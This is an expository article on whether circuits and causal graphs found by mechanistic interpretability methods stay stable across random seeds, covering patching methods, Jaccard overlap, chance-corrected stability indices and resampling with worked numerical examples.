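# Stability of discovered circuits and causal graphs across random seeds, and what it shows about their validity

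## Circuits, causal graphs and what a random seed changes

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what the parts of a trained neural network compute and how they pass results to one another. Its methods usually return a structure, such as a circuit or a causal graph. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who found it, produces a particular behaviour. A causal graph is a set of arrows between variables inside the network, where each arrow represents a claim that one variable influences another. Researchers often support such a structure by reporting that it is sparse (it keeps only a small share of the possible connections) and stable across random seeds.

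A random seed is the number that initializes a program's random number generator, so reusing a seed repeats the same random draws and changing it produces new ones. A claim that a result is stable across seeds means that researchers ran a procedure several times with different seeds and got similar answers. The strength of this evidence depends on which draws changed between runs and what the agreement is meant to prove.

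### Components, edges and patching

Language models such as GPT-2 are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. In each layer, the network's components read from this stream and add their output to it. Attention heads move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single position. A component's activations are the numbers it outputs on a given text. An edge is a connection through which a later component reads an earlier one's output. Since a component can read from every component before it, a network has far more candidate edges than components.

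Much of the field's shared vocabulary comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Success was measured by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. The proposed circuit has 26 heads. In its main pathway, "Duplicate Token Heads" detect that John has occurred twice, "S-Inhibition Heads" (S for subject) steer later heads away from John, and "Name Mover Heads" copy the remaining name to the output.

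Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means overwriting its output and checking how the model's answer changes. The simplest method is to overwrite the output with zeros, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the output's usual average. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros and instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over sentences that contain three unrelated names. A head ablated this way still passes on the information that a name is present, but not which name it is.

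Activation patching replaces chosen activations in a model's run on one prompt with activations saved from its run on another, then measures how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Noising puts activations from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt, and shows which activations are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run, and shows which are sufficient to restore it.

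Noising and denoising can return different components from the same network. Suppose that component C gives the right answer only when it receives correct input from both A and B. Noising either input breaks the answer, so noising finds all three components. Denoising only one input doesn't restore the answer, because the other is still corrupted, so denoising finds only C. If correct input from either A or B is enough, denoising finds all three and noising finds only C. Real networks contain such redundancy. Wang and colleagues found "Backup Name Mover Heads" that copy the name to the output only after the regular ones are ablated.

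The interventions above act on whole components. Path patching narrows the swap to a single edge by letting only one chosen later component receive the replaced output.

### From edge scores to a circuit

Automated circuit discovery turns such interventions into a procedure. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, break it into three steps: score every edge on every prompt, average the scores over the prompts, and apply a selection rule, in the simplest case a cut-off. The score of edge *e* on a clean prompt *x* with a corrupted partner *x′* is

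$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

Here *Y* is the output measure, such as the logit difference, and *M_e* is the signal the edge carries. The score is the change in *Y* when only that edge carries the corrupted signal.

On the indirect-object task, the clean prompt might be the sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted one "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The table gives invented figures for three edges and three prompt pairs. Each entry is the score with its sign reversed, so it measures the fall in logit difference.

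| Edge | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Average | Above a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Inhibition Head to Name Mover Head | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 | yes |
| Duplicate Token Head to S-Inhibition Head | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | yes |
| Unrelated head to output | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | no |

The edge in the middle row exceeds the cutoff for inclusion by 0.1. If the first pair in the sample had been replaced by a sentence on which this edge accounts for only 0.3, its average would be 0.4 and it would be left out of the circuit, even though the network would be the same.

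Exact scoring takes two runs of the model per edge and prompt, which is too much computation for large models. Edge attribution patching, a common shortcut, estimates the score by multiplying the difference in activation between the two prompts by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a small change at that edge. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe two other families of methods in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. ACDC, an early automated method, removes edges one at a time as long as the output hardly changes. Masking methods give every edge an adjustable weight and train all the weights together until a small set of edges remains that preserves the behaviour.

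Researchers then test the circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything else and measuring how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues added two criteria, completeness (the circuit contains every component that the model uses for the task) and minimality (it contains no others), and reported that their own circuit failed the hardest of their tests. Faithfulness scores also depend on which edges the test keeps. Makou and colleagues compared a strict test, which keeps only the selected edges, with a lenient one, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component that a selected edge starts from. The lenient test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

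### Features, and causal graphs over features

Heads and MLPs make awkward units because one component often takes part in many unrelated behaviours, so many researchers work with features instead. Features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate, smaller network that researchers train on the recorded activations of the network under study. It learns a large set of directions and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Each direction is a feature, and its weight in the sum is its coefficient. For example, the public autoencoders of one common type for Pythia-70M, a small research model, have 32,768 features and use 16 of them at each token position (Li, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*). The encoder scores all the features, keeps the 16 largest positive scores as coefficients, and sets the rest to zero. Features are the product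 of a second training process with its own random start, and cannot be read directly off the language model's weights.

A learned causal graph over features is an estimate of which features drive which. The underlying statistical problem, as *Concomitant DAG Learning* (2026) states it, is to recover a directed graph without loops from samples of the variables' joint distribution alone. The method's only input is a table of observed values. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, offer a typical example. They trained autoencoders with 256 features on activations of GPT-2 Medium, one for each of three sets of 300 reasoning questions, and took the 64 most frequently active features in each. They then looked for a 64-by-64 matrix of weights *W* that minimises

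$$\|C - CW\|^2 + \lambda_1 \|W\|_1 + \lambda_2 h(W)$$

where *C* has a row for each question and a column for each feature. The first term rewards predicting each feature from the others, the second pushes weights towards zero, and *h* is zero only when the arrows form no loop. The resulting graphs had 226 to 260 arrows, between 5.5% and 6.3% of the possible ones. Such an arrow comes from a regression on recorded activations, whereas an edge in the indirect-object circuit comes from an intervention in the running network. The attribution graphs that Li studies are closer to circuits in this respect, since their entries are derivatives of one feature's score with respect to another feature's coefficient, computed through the network itself.

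### Five things that go by the name of "seed"

The training seed of the network under study sets its initial weights and, usually, the order of its training data, so a new seed produces a different network. Comparing circuits across these networks shows whether the training recipe reliably produces a given circuit or whether the circuit arose by chance in one network. OpenAI released only one trained copy of GPT-2 small, so studies of that copy alone can't make this comparison.

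Changing the autoencoder's training seed changes the set of features it learns but leaves the language model the same, which helps test whether the features belong to the model's activations or to one run of the autoencoder. Li found no public release of the relevant type with a second training seed, and so trained autoencoders in eight runs. Six runs started from different initial values, while the other two shared their initial values and saw the data in different orders. A single seed number often controls both the initial values and the data order. All eight runs reconstructed the activations almost equally well, with between 10.90% and 10.94% of the variance unexplained at the earlier of the two layers, but reconstruction error does not show whether the runs learned the same features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that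 only some features recur across runs, and that these carry most of the signal needed for reconstruction and prediction. This makes graphs over features difficult to compare across runs, because someone must first decide which feature in one run corresponds to which in another.

A seed may also set only the starting point of a search, which is the initial weights of an edge mask or of the matrix *W* in a causal graph. Repeating the search with the same network, features and data then tests the optimiser. If the answers differ, either the objective has several solutions of similar quality or the search stopped too early. If they agree, the search easily reaches an answer for this objective on these data, though the objective may still be the wrong one for the purpose.

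The seed can also change the sample of prompts. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, so a new seed means new sentences. Repeating the discovery on them measures sampling error and tests whether the circuit belongs to the task or to the particular sentences. Méloux and colleagues ran this test by bootstrapping. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and repeated the whole discovery on each. They had good reason to expect the circuits to vary, because even the exact effect of an edge in GPT-2 small varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean.

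Finally, a seed can control the corruption. Some methods add random noise to the representation of the prompt, and others take the replacement activation from a randomly chosen prompt. Repeating the experiment with new seeds shows whether the result depends on one particular draw, but not whether it depends on choices that stay fixed, such as the strength of the noise. Heimersheim and Nanda point to experiments in which the model could still recover the right answer when the noise was only slightly weaker than in the study that popularised the technique.

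Reporting "five seeds" therefore doesn't establish what varied between runs or how similar the resulting graphs were. Meherab and colleagues call their graphs "stable across seeds" and list the seeds as 42 to 46, but they don't state which stages those seeds reset. The spread they report, 5.654 ± 0.625, is for a score that compares the effects of well-connected features with those of random ones. They don't report how many arrows two runs share.

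### Repeats that cannot disagree

Méloux and colleagues note that, for a fixed clean prompt and a fixed corruption, the effect of an edge is an exact quantity that can be computed by running the network. Averaging these effects and applying a cut-off uses no random numbers, so running the pipeline on the same prompts under seeds 0 to 4 will give the same edges five times, apart from possible rounding differences. The Jaccard overlap (the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either) will then be 1. The same is true of the gradient shortcut, which is also a fixed function of the prompts. This agreement is not evidence that the pipeline has found a mechanism, because a rule that kept every twentieth edge in alphabetical order would also agree perfectly across seeds.

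The problem is harder to notice when a test re-runs only the late stages of a method. In *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, Javidnia (2026) recorded about 200,000 activations from one layer of the language model Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and sorted them into 128 clusters. Javidnia then linked neighbouring clusters into a graph, fitted a local coordinate system to each cluster, and measured how far the coordinate systems of linked clusters disagree and how this disagreement builds up around closed loops of links. The seed test kept the activations and the cluster graph and re-ran the later stages under five seeds. In every run, the largest connected part of the graph had 90 clusters and 84 loop-closing links, and 183 links could be used to compare neighbouring clusters.

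Javidnia lists these constant counts among the signs of stability. They could hardly have come out otherwise, because the seeds never touched the graph that determines them. A control experiment in the same preprint bears this out. Javidnia replaced every local coordinate system with a random one, and the counts were 90, 84 and 183 once more, although the average disagreement around loops rose from 0.554 to 1.002. The counts do move when the activations change: across six layers of the same model, the number of loop-closing links ranged from 24 to 101. (Another layer is a bigger change than another clustering seed, so this range is no estimate of what a full repeat would give.)

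The test is informative about quantities that the seeds could affect. The average disagreement around loops stayed between 0.5445 and 0.5582, which is good evidence that the late fitting steps add little noise. Javidnia also states that the experiment does not fully reseed data extraction and clustering, and the abstract claims stability only across "downstream seeds". A reader who misses the word "downstream" may conclude that the method is stable under full reseeding, which the test does not show.

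### Choices that no seed varies

Changing the seed changes only the random draws inside a procedure. The analyst chooses the output measure, the type of ablation, the corrupted prompt, the cut-off and what counts as a component. In the example where C needs both A and B, noising finds three components and denoising finds one. Each method would give the same result however many times it was repeated with new seeds, so the two would still disagree.

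The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, swapping one name for another while keeping the sentence pattern locates the components that represent the names, while replacing the repeated "John" with "Alice" locates those that depend on a name occurring twice. Wang and colleagues chose to leave MLPs out of their investigation, so no new seed would have put one into their circuit. Knocking out any single MLP other than the first did little damage, but the model could no longer do the task when all the later ones were knocked out.

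Méloux and colleagues use "variance" for changes that come from resampling the data and "robustness" for sensitivity to the analyst's settings. They found that both resampling and the settings had large effects.

### Four things that "real" can mean

Someone who calls a circuit or a graph real may mean only that its parts have causal effects in the network being studied. Ablation and patching test that claim directly by intervening on those parts, and the resulting change in the model's output is the evidence. Repeating the tests over different prompts and corruptions helps rule out a fluke of the sample.

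A much stronger claim is that the structure is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data and the stated criteria would single it out from all others. Backup heads already cast doubt on this claim, and Heimersheim and Nanda observe that researchers typically do not even claim to have found the smallest sufficient set of components. Repeating the search gives only weak evidence for or against identifiability. Méloux and colleagues warn that circuits which change under resampling are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it, since small samples and approximate scores could cause the same changes. Agreement does not prove uniqueness either, because a search that always breaks ties in the same way will return the same circuit out of many equally good ones.

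"Real" can also mean that the structure recurs when someone trains the network again. This is a narrow form of the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar features and circuits appear across different models. Of the five seeds, only the network's training seed is relevant here. Makou and colleagues cite work that found consistent indirect-object circuits across Pythia models of different sizes, which is related evidence but compares sizes rather than seeds. A circuit that does not recur can still be a correct account of the network in which researchers found it, since two networks may solve the same task in different ways.

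The last claim is the human label, such as "Name Mover Head", which means that the head copies names. An edge list cannot show that this is true, however often it recurs. Wang and colleagues tested the label separately. They took the model's internal state at a name token, passed it through the head's output weights as if the head had attended to that token alone, and checked whether the name was among the five top-scoring tokens. It was in more than 95% of cases for all three Name Mover Heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Labels borrowed from other tasks need the same care. For example, the indirect-object circuit also contains induction heads, which are known from earlier work for continuing repeated sequences, but in this circuit their output signals that John has already appeared.

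## Jaccard overlap and its chance level

Most studies that compare circuits from different runs use the Jaccard overlap, also called the Jaccard index. In symbols, for two edge sets *A* and *B*, it is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with no edge in common score 0.

Scores in between look worse than the agreement they describe. If both circuits have *k* edges and share *m* of them, the union has 2*k* − *m* edges, so *J* = *m*/(2*k* − *m*). Solving for the fraction of each circuit that also appears in the other gives

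$$\frac{m}{k} = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

A *J* of 0.8 therefore means that the circuits share 89% of their edges, and a *J* of 0.5 means that they share 67%. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) compared 7,561 analyses of the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, each with a different combination of settings, and reports that the median pair of circuits shares 4% of its edges. That figure is a percentage of the union, so two circuits of equal size with this score would have 7.7% of their edges in common.

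### The overlap of random circuits

Two runs that choose edges at random will still agree on some of them. Suppose a network has *n* candidate edges and each run picks *k*. Any edge in the first circuit has a probability of *k*/*n* of being in the second, so the expected number of shared edges is *k*²/*n*. Substituting this for *m* gives the chance level:

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k^2/n}{2k - k^2/n} = \frac{k}{2n-k} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

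where *p* = *k*/*n* is the density, the share of candidate edges that each circuit keeps.

| Density | Chance level of *J* | Perfect agreement as a multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 199 |
| 5% | 0.026 | 39 |
| 10% | 0.053 | 19 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 3 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 1.2 |

Readers can't interpret a stability score without knowing the circuits' density. A *J* of 0.8 is strong agreement between circuits that keep 5% of the edges, but slightly worse than chance between circuits that keep 90%.

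The formula is approximate because it calculates the ratio from the average number of shared edges, which gives a slightly lower value than averaging the ratio itself. When each circuit contains three of ten candidate edges, the formula gives 0.176 and the exact average is 0.201. The error shrinks quickly as circuits grow.

### Unequal sizes and very small circuits

The index can reach 1 only if the circuits are the same size. If *A* has *a* edges and *B* has *b*, with *a* < *b*, then *J* is at most *a*/*b*, which it reaches when *A* lies inside *B*. A 100-edge circuit inside a 400-edge circuit scores 0.25, the same as two 100-edge circuits that share only 40 edges. In the first case, the runs may differ only in how many edges they kept, but in the second, most of each circuit's edges are missing from the other.

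Containment is the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger one. It separates the two cases, since it is 1 in the first and 0.4 in the second. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports both measures. The method alternates between removing low-scoring edges and training a small add-on to the network, so that the behaviour comes to depend on fewer connections. Senthil Kumar ran it with three seeds on each of eight models and four tasks. The table gives medians over pairs of seeds, with the chance level for random edge sets of the same sizes.

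| Task | Containment | *J* | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.93 | 0.53 | 205 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.89 | 0.68 | 59 |
| Repeating a sequence | 0.95 | 0.83 | 243 |
| Completing a Python docstring | 0.94 | 0.76 | 45 |

On the indirect-object task, the runs largely agree on a core of edges and differ in how many further edges they keep. The median *J* is 0.53, but the median containment is 0.93, and circuits of equal size with that containment would have a *J* of 0.87. Differences in size therefore account for most of the amount by which *J* falls below 1. The two medians are consistent with a smaller circuit that has about 60% as many edges as the larger, though this is only a rough reading, since the median pair on one measure need not be the median pair on the other.

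Containment also has a chance level, equal to the density of the larger circuit. A circuit that keeps 90% of all edges will contain about 90% of an unrelated circuit by chance. High containment therefore suggests that two circuits are similar only when the larger one is sparse.

Jaccard overlap is also hard to interpret when circuits are very small. Two 3-edge circuits can share zero, one, two or three edges, so *J* can only be 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, and swapping a single edge takes it from 1 to 0.5. Some of Senthil Kumar's circuits are this small. In the model Gemma-3-1B, the sequence-repeating circuit has a median of 3 edges out of 3,537 candidates. Two such circuits with one edge in common would score 0.2, or about 390 times chance, even though two of the three edges in each circuit are missing from the other.

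### Correcting for chance

The simplest correction is to divide *J* by its chance level, as in the last column of Senthil Kumar's table. The resulting multiple shows how far a method is from guessing, but its upper limit depends on density. Perfect agreement is 199 times chance at 1% density and 3 times chance at 50%. In the table above, the docstring circuits have the second-highest *J* but the lowest multiple.

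Multiples of chance can also mislead when an average includes circuits of very different sizes. Mahale's circuits have a mean *J* of 0.14. At the median size of 200 edges the chance level is 0.0031, so Mahale puts the observed overlap at about 45 times chance, and adds that beating chance at this scale "is not evidence of much". But the sizes range from 10 to 10,000 edges, and 27% of the circuits have 10,000, where the chance level is 0.18. Averaged over all pairs of sizes, in the proportions Mahale lists, the chance level is about 0.023, which makes the observed overlap only about 6 times chance.

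Another approach is to measure how far the agreement has moved from chance towards perfection. It comes from research on feature selection, the choice of which input variables a predictive model should use. (These "features" are columns of a dataset and have nothing to do with sparse autoencoders.) The problem has the same form as comparing circuits: repeated runs each select a subset of a fixed list. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* (2007), proposed an index based on the size of the intersection. For two subsets of size *k* that share *m* items out of *n*, it is

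$$K = \frac{m - k^2/n}{k - k^2/n} = \frac{m/k - p}{1-p}$$

The numerator is the number of shared items minus the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the largest value this difference could take. The index is 1 for identical subsets, close to 0 for random ones, and negative for subsets that overlap less than expected by chance.

The two corrections can rank the same results in opposite orders. Makou and colleagues report the average density of the circuits in each Pythia model and the mean *J* between repeated extractions under the same condition. The corrected figures below are not in their paper but are calculated from these means, assuming that all circuits in a model are the same size.

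| | Pythia-70m | Pythia-1.4b |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 30.9% | 2.8% |
| Mean *J* | 0.795 | 0.385 |
| Chance level | 0.183 | 0.014 |
| Multiple of chance | 4.4 | 27 |
| Largest possible multiple | 5.5 | 70 |
| Shared fraction of each circuit | 89% | 56% |
| Kuncheva's index | 0.83 | 0.54 |

The larger model's circuits look six times as stable when overlap is expressed as a multiple of chance, but the smaller model's circuits are clearly more stable by Kuncheva's index. The multiple is useful for checking whether the method does better than guessing, but it favors sparse circuits because guessing does so badly at low density. The index is a better measure of how much of a circuit would reappear in another run. Correcting for chance makes little difference for sparse circuits. For Pythia-1.4b, the index is 0.54 and the uncorrected shared fraction is 56%.

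Kuncheva's index requires subsets of equal size, which circuit discovery often doesn't produce. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, began instead from the properties that a stability measure ought to have:

- It is defined for any collection of subsets, including subsets of different sizes.
- It falls whenever the choice of items becomes more variable on average.
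- It has upper and lower limits that do not depend on the number of items available or selected.
- It reaches its maximum only when every run selects exactly the same items.
- Its expected value is the same constant for every kind of purely random selection.

The Jaccard index fails the last requirement, and a multiple of chance fails the one about limits. The measure that Nogueira and colleagues propose meets all five. With *M* runs, *n* candidate edges, an average circuit size of *k̄*, and *f_e* for the share of runs that select edge *e*, it is

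$$\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_e \frac{M}{M-1} f_e(1-f_e)}{\frac{\bar{k}}{n}\left(1-\frac{\bar{k}}{n}\right)}$$

The numerator is the variance of each edge's selection across runs, averaged over edges. An edge's variance is zero if every run keeps it or every run drops it, and largest if half of the runs keep it. The denominator is the variance that random selection at the same average size would produce. When all circuits have the same size, the measure equals the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs of runs.

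The measure still treats a difference in size as instability, as any measure must if only identical selections can reach its maximum. When the 100-edge circuit lies inside the 400-edge one and there are 10,000 candidate edges, the 300 edges found only in the larger circuit each have *f_e* = ½. The measure is then 0.38, while *J* is 0.25 and containment is 1. A study whose circuits vary in size needs to report containment as well.

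Nogueira and Brown (2016) had earlier found, in *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection*, that Pearson correlation has all the properties they then required of a stability measure. It can be applied to circuits by writing each one as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per candidate edge, and correlating the lists. For two circuits of equal size, this again gives Kuncheva's index. The 2018 measure adds confidence intervals and tests of whether one algorithm is more stable than another. According to a University of Manchester summary, no other measure had offered these.

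### Which edges count as candidates

Every chance level depends on *n*, and researchers have some freedom in choosing *n*. Mahale counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. With layers numbered from 0, a head in layer *b* can read from 1 + 13*b* earlier sources: the token's initial representation, plus 12 heads and one MLP from each earlier layer. Each head in Mahale's graph has three separate inputs, two that determine which positions it attends to and one that determines what it copies from them. Over 12 layers, this makes 31,320 edges into heads. Another 1,014 edges lead into MLPs and 157 into the final output.

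Senthil Kumar counts only 2,041 edges in the same model, because all the heads in a layer share a single input in that graph. A third option is to count only edges that at least one run selected, of which there were 464 in one study by Méloux and colleagues. The table shows how each choice affects the figures for a 50-edge circuit and the interpretation of *J* = 0.5 between two such circuits.

| Candidates | *n* | Chance level | *J* = 0.5 as a multiple of chance | Kuncheva's index at *J* = 0.5 |
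|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three inputs per head | 32,491 | 0.0008 | 650 | 0.67 |
| One attention input per layer | 2,041 | 0.012 | 40 | 0.66 |
| Edges ever selected | 464 | 0.057 | 9 | 0.63 |

The multiple changes by a factor of more than 70, while Kuncheva's index hardly moves. (The first two rows also describe different objects, since one edge into a layer's shared attention input stands for 36 edges in the finer graph.)

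A chance level computed over the full graph is easy to beat, because most edges have almost no effect on any given task. A method that merely avoids those edges will score well above chance, even if it chooses arbitrarily among the rest. Counting only the edges that at least one run selected gives a stricter test, since it measures whether the runs agree on anything beyond a common pool of plausible edges. But this pool comes from the runs themselves, and with few runs it is too small for a fair comparison. In the extreme case of two circuits of equal size and a pool consisting of their union, the approximate chance level is never below the observed *J*, and it is 0.33 when the circuits share no edges.

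Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show how much can depend on the baseline. They trained an ordinary (dense) transformer and one with 75% of its weights held at zero to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They extracted circuits from both and grouped the connections into bundles by layer, component type and relation to the circuits for simpler proofs. They compared the ten highest-scoring bundles from each network. Although this compares two different models rather than repeated runs on one, the same arithmetic applies.

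On proofs that both networks solved, the overlap was 0.163. Uniform random draws from the 37 bundles that had appeared in any top ten averaged 0.126, and only 4% of simulated averages reached the observed value. A second baseline, which drew from the same pool but favoured bundles with high scores in each network, averaged 0.155, and 32% of its simulated averages reached the observed value. So the small excess over the uniform baseline may show only that both networks have some high-scoring bundles, with no further agreement on which of them belong at the top.

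A baseline can also miss a source of agreement. When Sheng and Fu compared the ten attention heads with the most selected connections in each of two networks, the overlap was 0.666, against 0.199 for random draws from the 31 heads that had ever made a top ten. None of this excess was reliable, because many heads had the same number of connections and the program broke ties in numerical order, which led it to pick the same heads in both networks. With ties broken at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. The random baseline did not reveal the problem because drawing heads at random removes every source of agreement, including the shared numbering.

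Chance levels also matter when comparing experiments. Among models trained only on worked examples, the overlap between the dense and sparse networks was about 0.14 with eight layers and about 0.41 with four. The chance level was also higher with four layers, at 0.38 to 0.39 compared with 0.14 to 0.17 with eight, and no task in either group had an overlap clearly above chance. The higher overlap is therefore not evidence that the shallower networks have more circuitry in common.

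Sheng and Fu also repeated the extraction on one network with two different seeds, which is closer to the usual stability claim. The overlap was between 0.78 and 0.80. For the sparse network, random draws from each run's own candidates overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. The formula gives a chance level of 0.76 when ten bundles are picked from a pool of about twelve, so two runs would choose nearly the same bundles even at random. For the dense network, the overlap exceeded chance by 0.17 to 0.18.

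### Pairs of runs are not independent

With more than two runs, researchers usually report the mean *J* over all pairs. Five runs give 10 pairs and 100 runs give 4,950, but the number of pairs overstates the evidence because each run appears in many of them. One unusual run out of five will lower four of the 10 scores.

If the scores of single pairs have variance σ², and the scores of two pairs with a run in common have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean over *R* runs is

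$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{J}) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{R(R-1)}\,\bigl[1 + 2(R-2)\rho\bigr]$$

Treating the pairs as independent means setting ρ to zero, but ρ can be as large as ½. At that value, the true standard error is twice the naive one for five runs and almost ten times the naive one for a hundred.

Suppose four runs overlap with one another at 0.9, and a fifth overlaps with each of them at 0.3. The mean overlap is 0.66. Its standard error is 0.10 if the ten pairwise scores are treated as if they were independent, but 0.24 if it is calculated by leaving out one run at a time. The second figure is larger because the mean rises to 0.9 when the fifth run is left out and falls to 0.6 when any one of the others is.

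The usual remedy is to bootstrap the runs by drawing *R* runs with replacement, recomputing the mean over their pairs, and repeating. Mahale does this with 10,000 repetitions and resamples whole analyses rather than pairs, for the reason just given. The method needs a fair number of runs because a resample often contains the same run twice, and a run overlaps perfectly with itself. Mahale found that these self-pairs made the intervals unusable in groups of two to five analyses, and reported those results without intervals. Studies with three or five seeds fall in this range. With three runs, one resample in nine consists of a single run repeated three times. In such cases, showing every pairwise score is more informative than an interval.

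The unit of resampling also determines which variation an interval measures. Sheng and Fu computed the 95% interval for the overlap of 0.163, which runs from 0.135 to 0.195, by resampling 16 combinations of task and circuit type. It shows how the result varies across those combinations for one pair of networks, but not what another pair would give. Senthil Kumar makes the same distinction when testing whether the new method yields smaller circuits. The test treats the 32 combinations of task and model as independent, rather than the 96 runs, because the three seeds in each combination share a model and data.

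Even two runs can rule out random selection. Two random 50-edge circuits in GPT-2 small would share 0.08 edges on average, while a *J* of 0.5 means that they share 33. Estimating how often the method returns the same circuit takes many more runs, and Senthil Kumar writes that three seeds "test stability, not uniqueness". If a search returns a different circuit one time in five, three runs will all miss it 51% of the time, and five runs will all miss it 33% of the time. Three matching runs are therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with a search that returns a different circuit up to 63% of the time. For five matching runs the limit is 45%, and lowering it to 5% takes 59 matching runs.

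### Using scores or ranks in place of sets

All the measures so far treat an edge as either in the circuit or out of it. An edge just above the cut-off in one run and just below it in the next counts as a full disagreement. The weighted Jaccard index avoids this by comparing the scores *u_e* and *v_e* that two runs give each edge:

$$J_w = \frac{\sum_e \min(|u_e|, |v_e|)}{\sum_e \max(|u_e|, |v_e|)}$$

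In the earlier example with three edges and a cut-off of 0.5, one edge averaged 0.6 on one sample of prompts and 0.4 on another. If the other scores stay at 2.1 and 0, the circuit shrinks from two edges to one and *J* is 0.5, while the weighted index is 0.93. A drawback of the weighted index is that a few large scores can dominate it, so it may be close to 1 for two runs that differ on most of the smaller edges. It also doesn't show whether an edge helps or hinders the behaviour, unless the signs enter separately, and it has no chance level that depends on density alone. Finally, it compares scores, whereas the researchers make their claims about the published circuit, which is a set.

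Rank correlation compares the order of the scores and ignores their size. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown prove in *On the Use of Spearman's Rho to Measure the Stability* that Spearman's correlation is the natural choice when the final result comes from averaging the ranks over runs. Its weakness for circuits is that it weights every rank equally. In a graph with 32,491 candidate edges and a 200-edge circuit, more than 99% of the ranked edges are outside the circuit, and many of these have effects near zero, so their order is mostly noise.

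Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list. For every depth *d*, it takes the share of items that two rankings have in common among their first *d* places, then averages these shares with weights that shrink by a constant factor at each step. Sheng and Fu set that factor to 0.9, which gives the first ten places about 86% of the weight in a long list. The repeated extractions scored between 0.86 and 0.88, while random orderings of the same candidates scored between 0.39 and 0.41. The two runs on the sparse network therefore agreed on the order of the bundles, even though the overlap between their top-ten sets barely exceeded chance. The drawbacks are that the analyst has to choose the factor and, again, a rule for ties, and that the result no longer shows how many edges two circuits have in common.

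## Sparsity, cut-offs and consensus circuits

Researchers who report a sparse circuit have usually set its density themselves. They set it directly with a top-*k* rule, which keeps the *k* highest-scoring edges, or less directly with a score cut-off or a penalty. In the causal graphs of Meherab and colleagues, for example, a larger λ₁ penalty gives fewer arrows. Liu, Roeder and Wasserman (2010) warn in *Stability Approach to Regularization Selection (StARS) for High Dimensional Graphical Models* that different penalties may lead to different scientific conclusions.

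Sparsity is more informative when the analyst fixes another quantity, such as accuracy, and lets the circuit's size vary. If the smallest circuit that keeps 95% of the model's accuracy is small, then few edges are enough for that accuracy. A rule that keeps 1% of the edges returns a 1% circuit from any network, so the size of that circuit is not evidence about the network.

The chosen density also affects stability, because it decides where the cut falls among the scores.

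### Small score changes and different edge sets

Suppose that an edge has a true average score *s*, that the cut-off is *c*, and that averaging over a sample of prompts leaves a roughly normal error with standard deviation σ. The probability that a run selects the edge is then

$$\pi = \Phi\left(\frac{s-c}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An edge whose true score equals the cut-off has a π of ½, however small the error.

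Méloux and colleagues measured a spread between prompts of about half the mean. With that spread, the estimated score of an edge whose true score is 0.6 has a standard error of 0.095 on a sample of 10 prompts, and a cut-off of 0.5 excludes the edge from 15% of such samples. With 100 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.03 and the cut-off almost never excludes that edge, but it still excludes an edge with a true score of 0.52 from 22% of samples. More prompts narrow the range of scores in which an edge's inclusion is uncertain, but many edges can still fall in that range if their scores cluster near the cut-off.

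An invented example shows how much crowding near the cut-off can lower the overlap between runs. A network has 10 strong edges, 100 weak edges with the same true score, and thousands of edges with a true score of zero. Each run adds a small error to every score and keeps the top *k* edges. The error is too small to lift any edge above one with a higher true score. At *k* = 20, each run contains the 10 strong edges and 10 weak ones, picked in effect at random. Two runs share the strong edges and, on average, 10 × 10/100 = 1 weak edge, so their Jaccard overlap is about 11/29, or 0.38.

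| *k* | Weak edges in each run | Expected shared edges | Approximate *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 10 | 11 | 0.38 |
| 33 | 23 | 15.3 | 0.30 |
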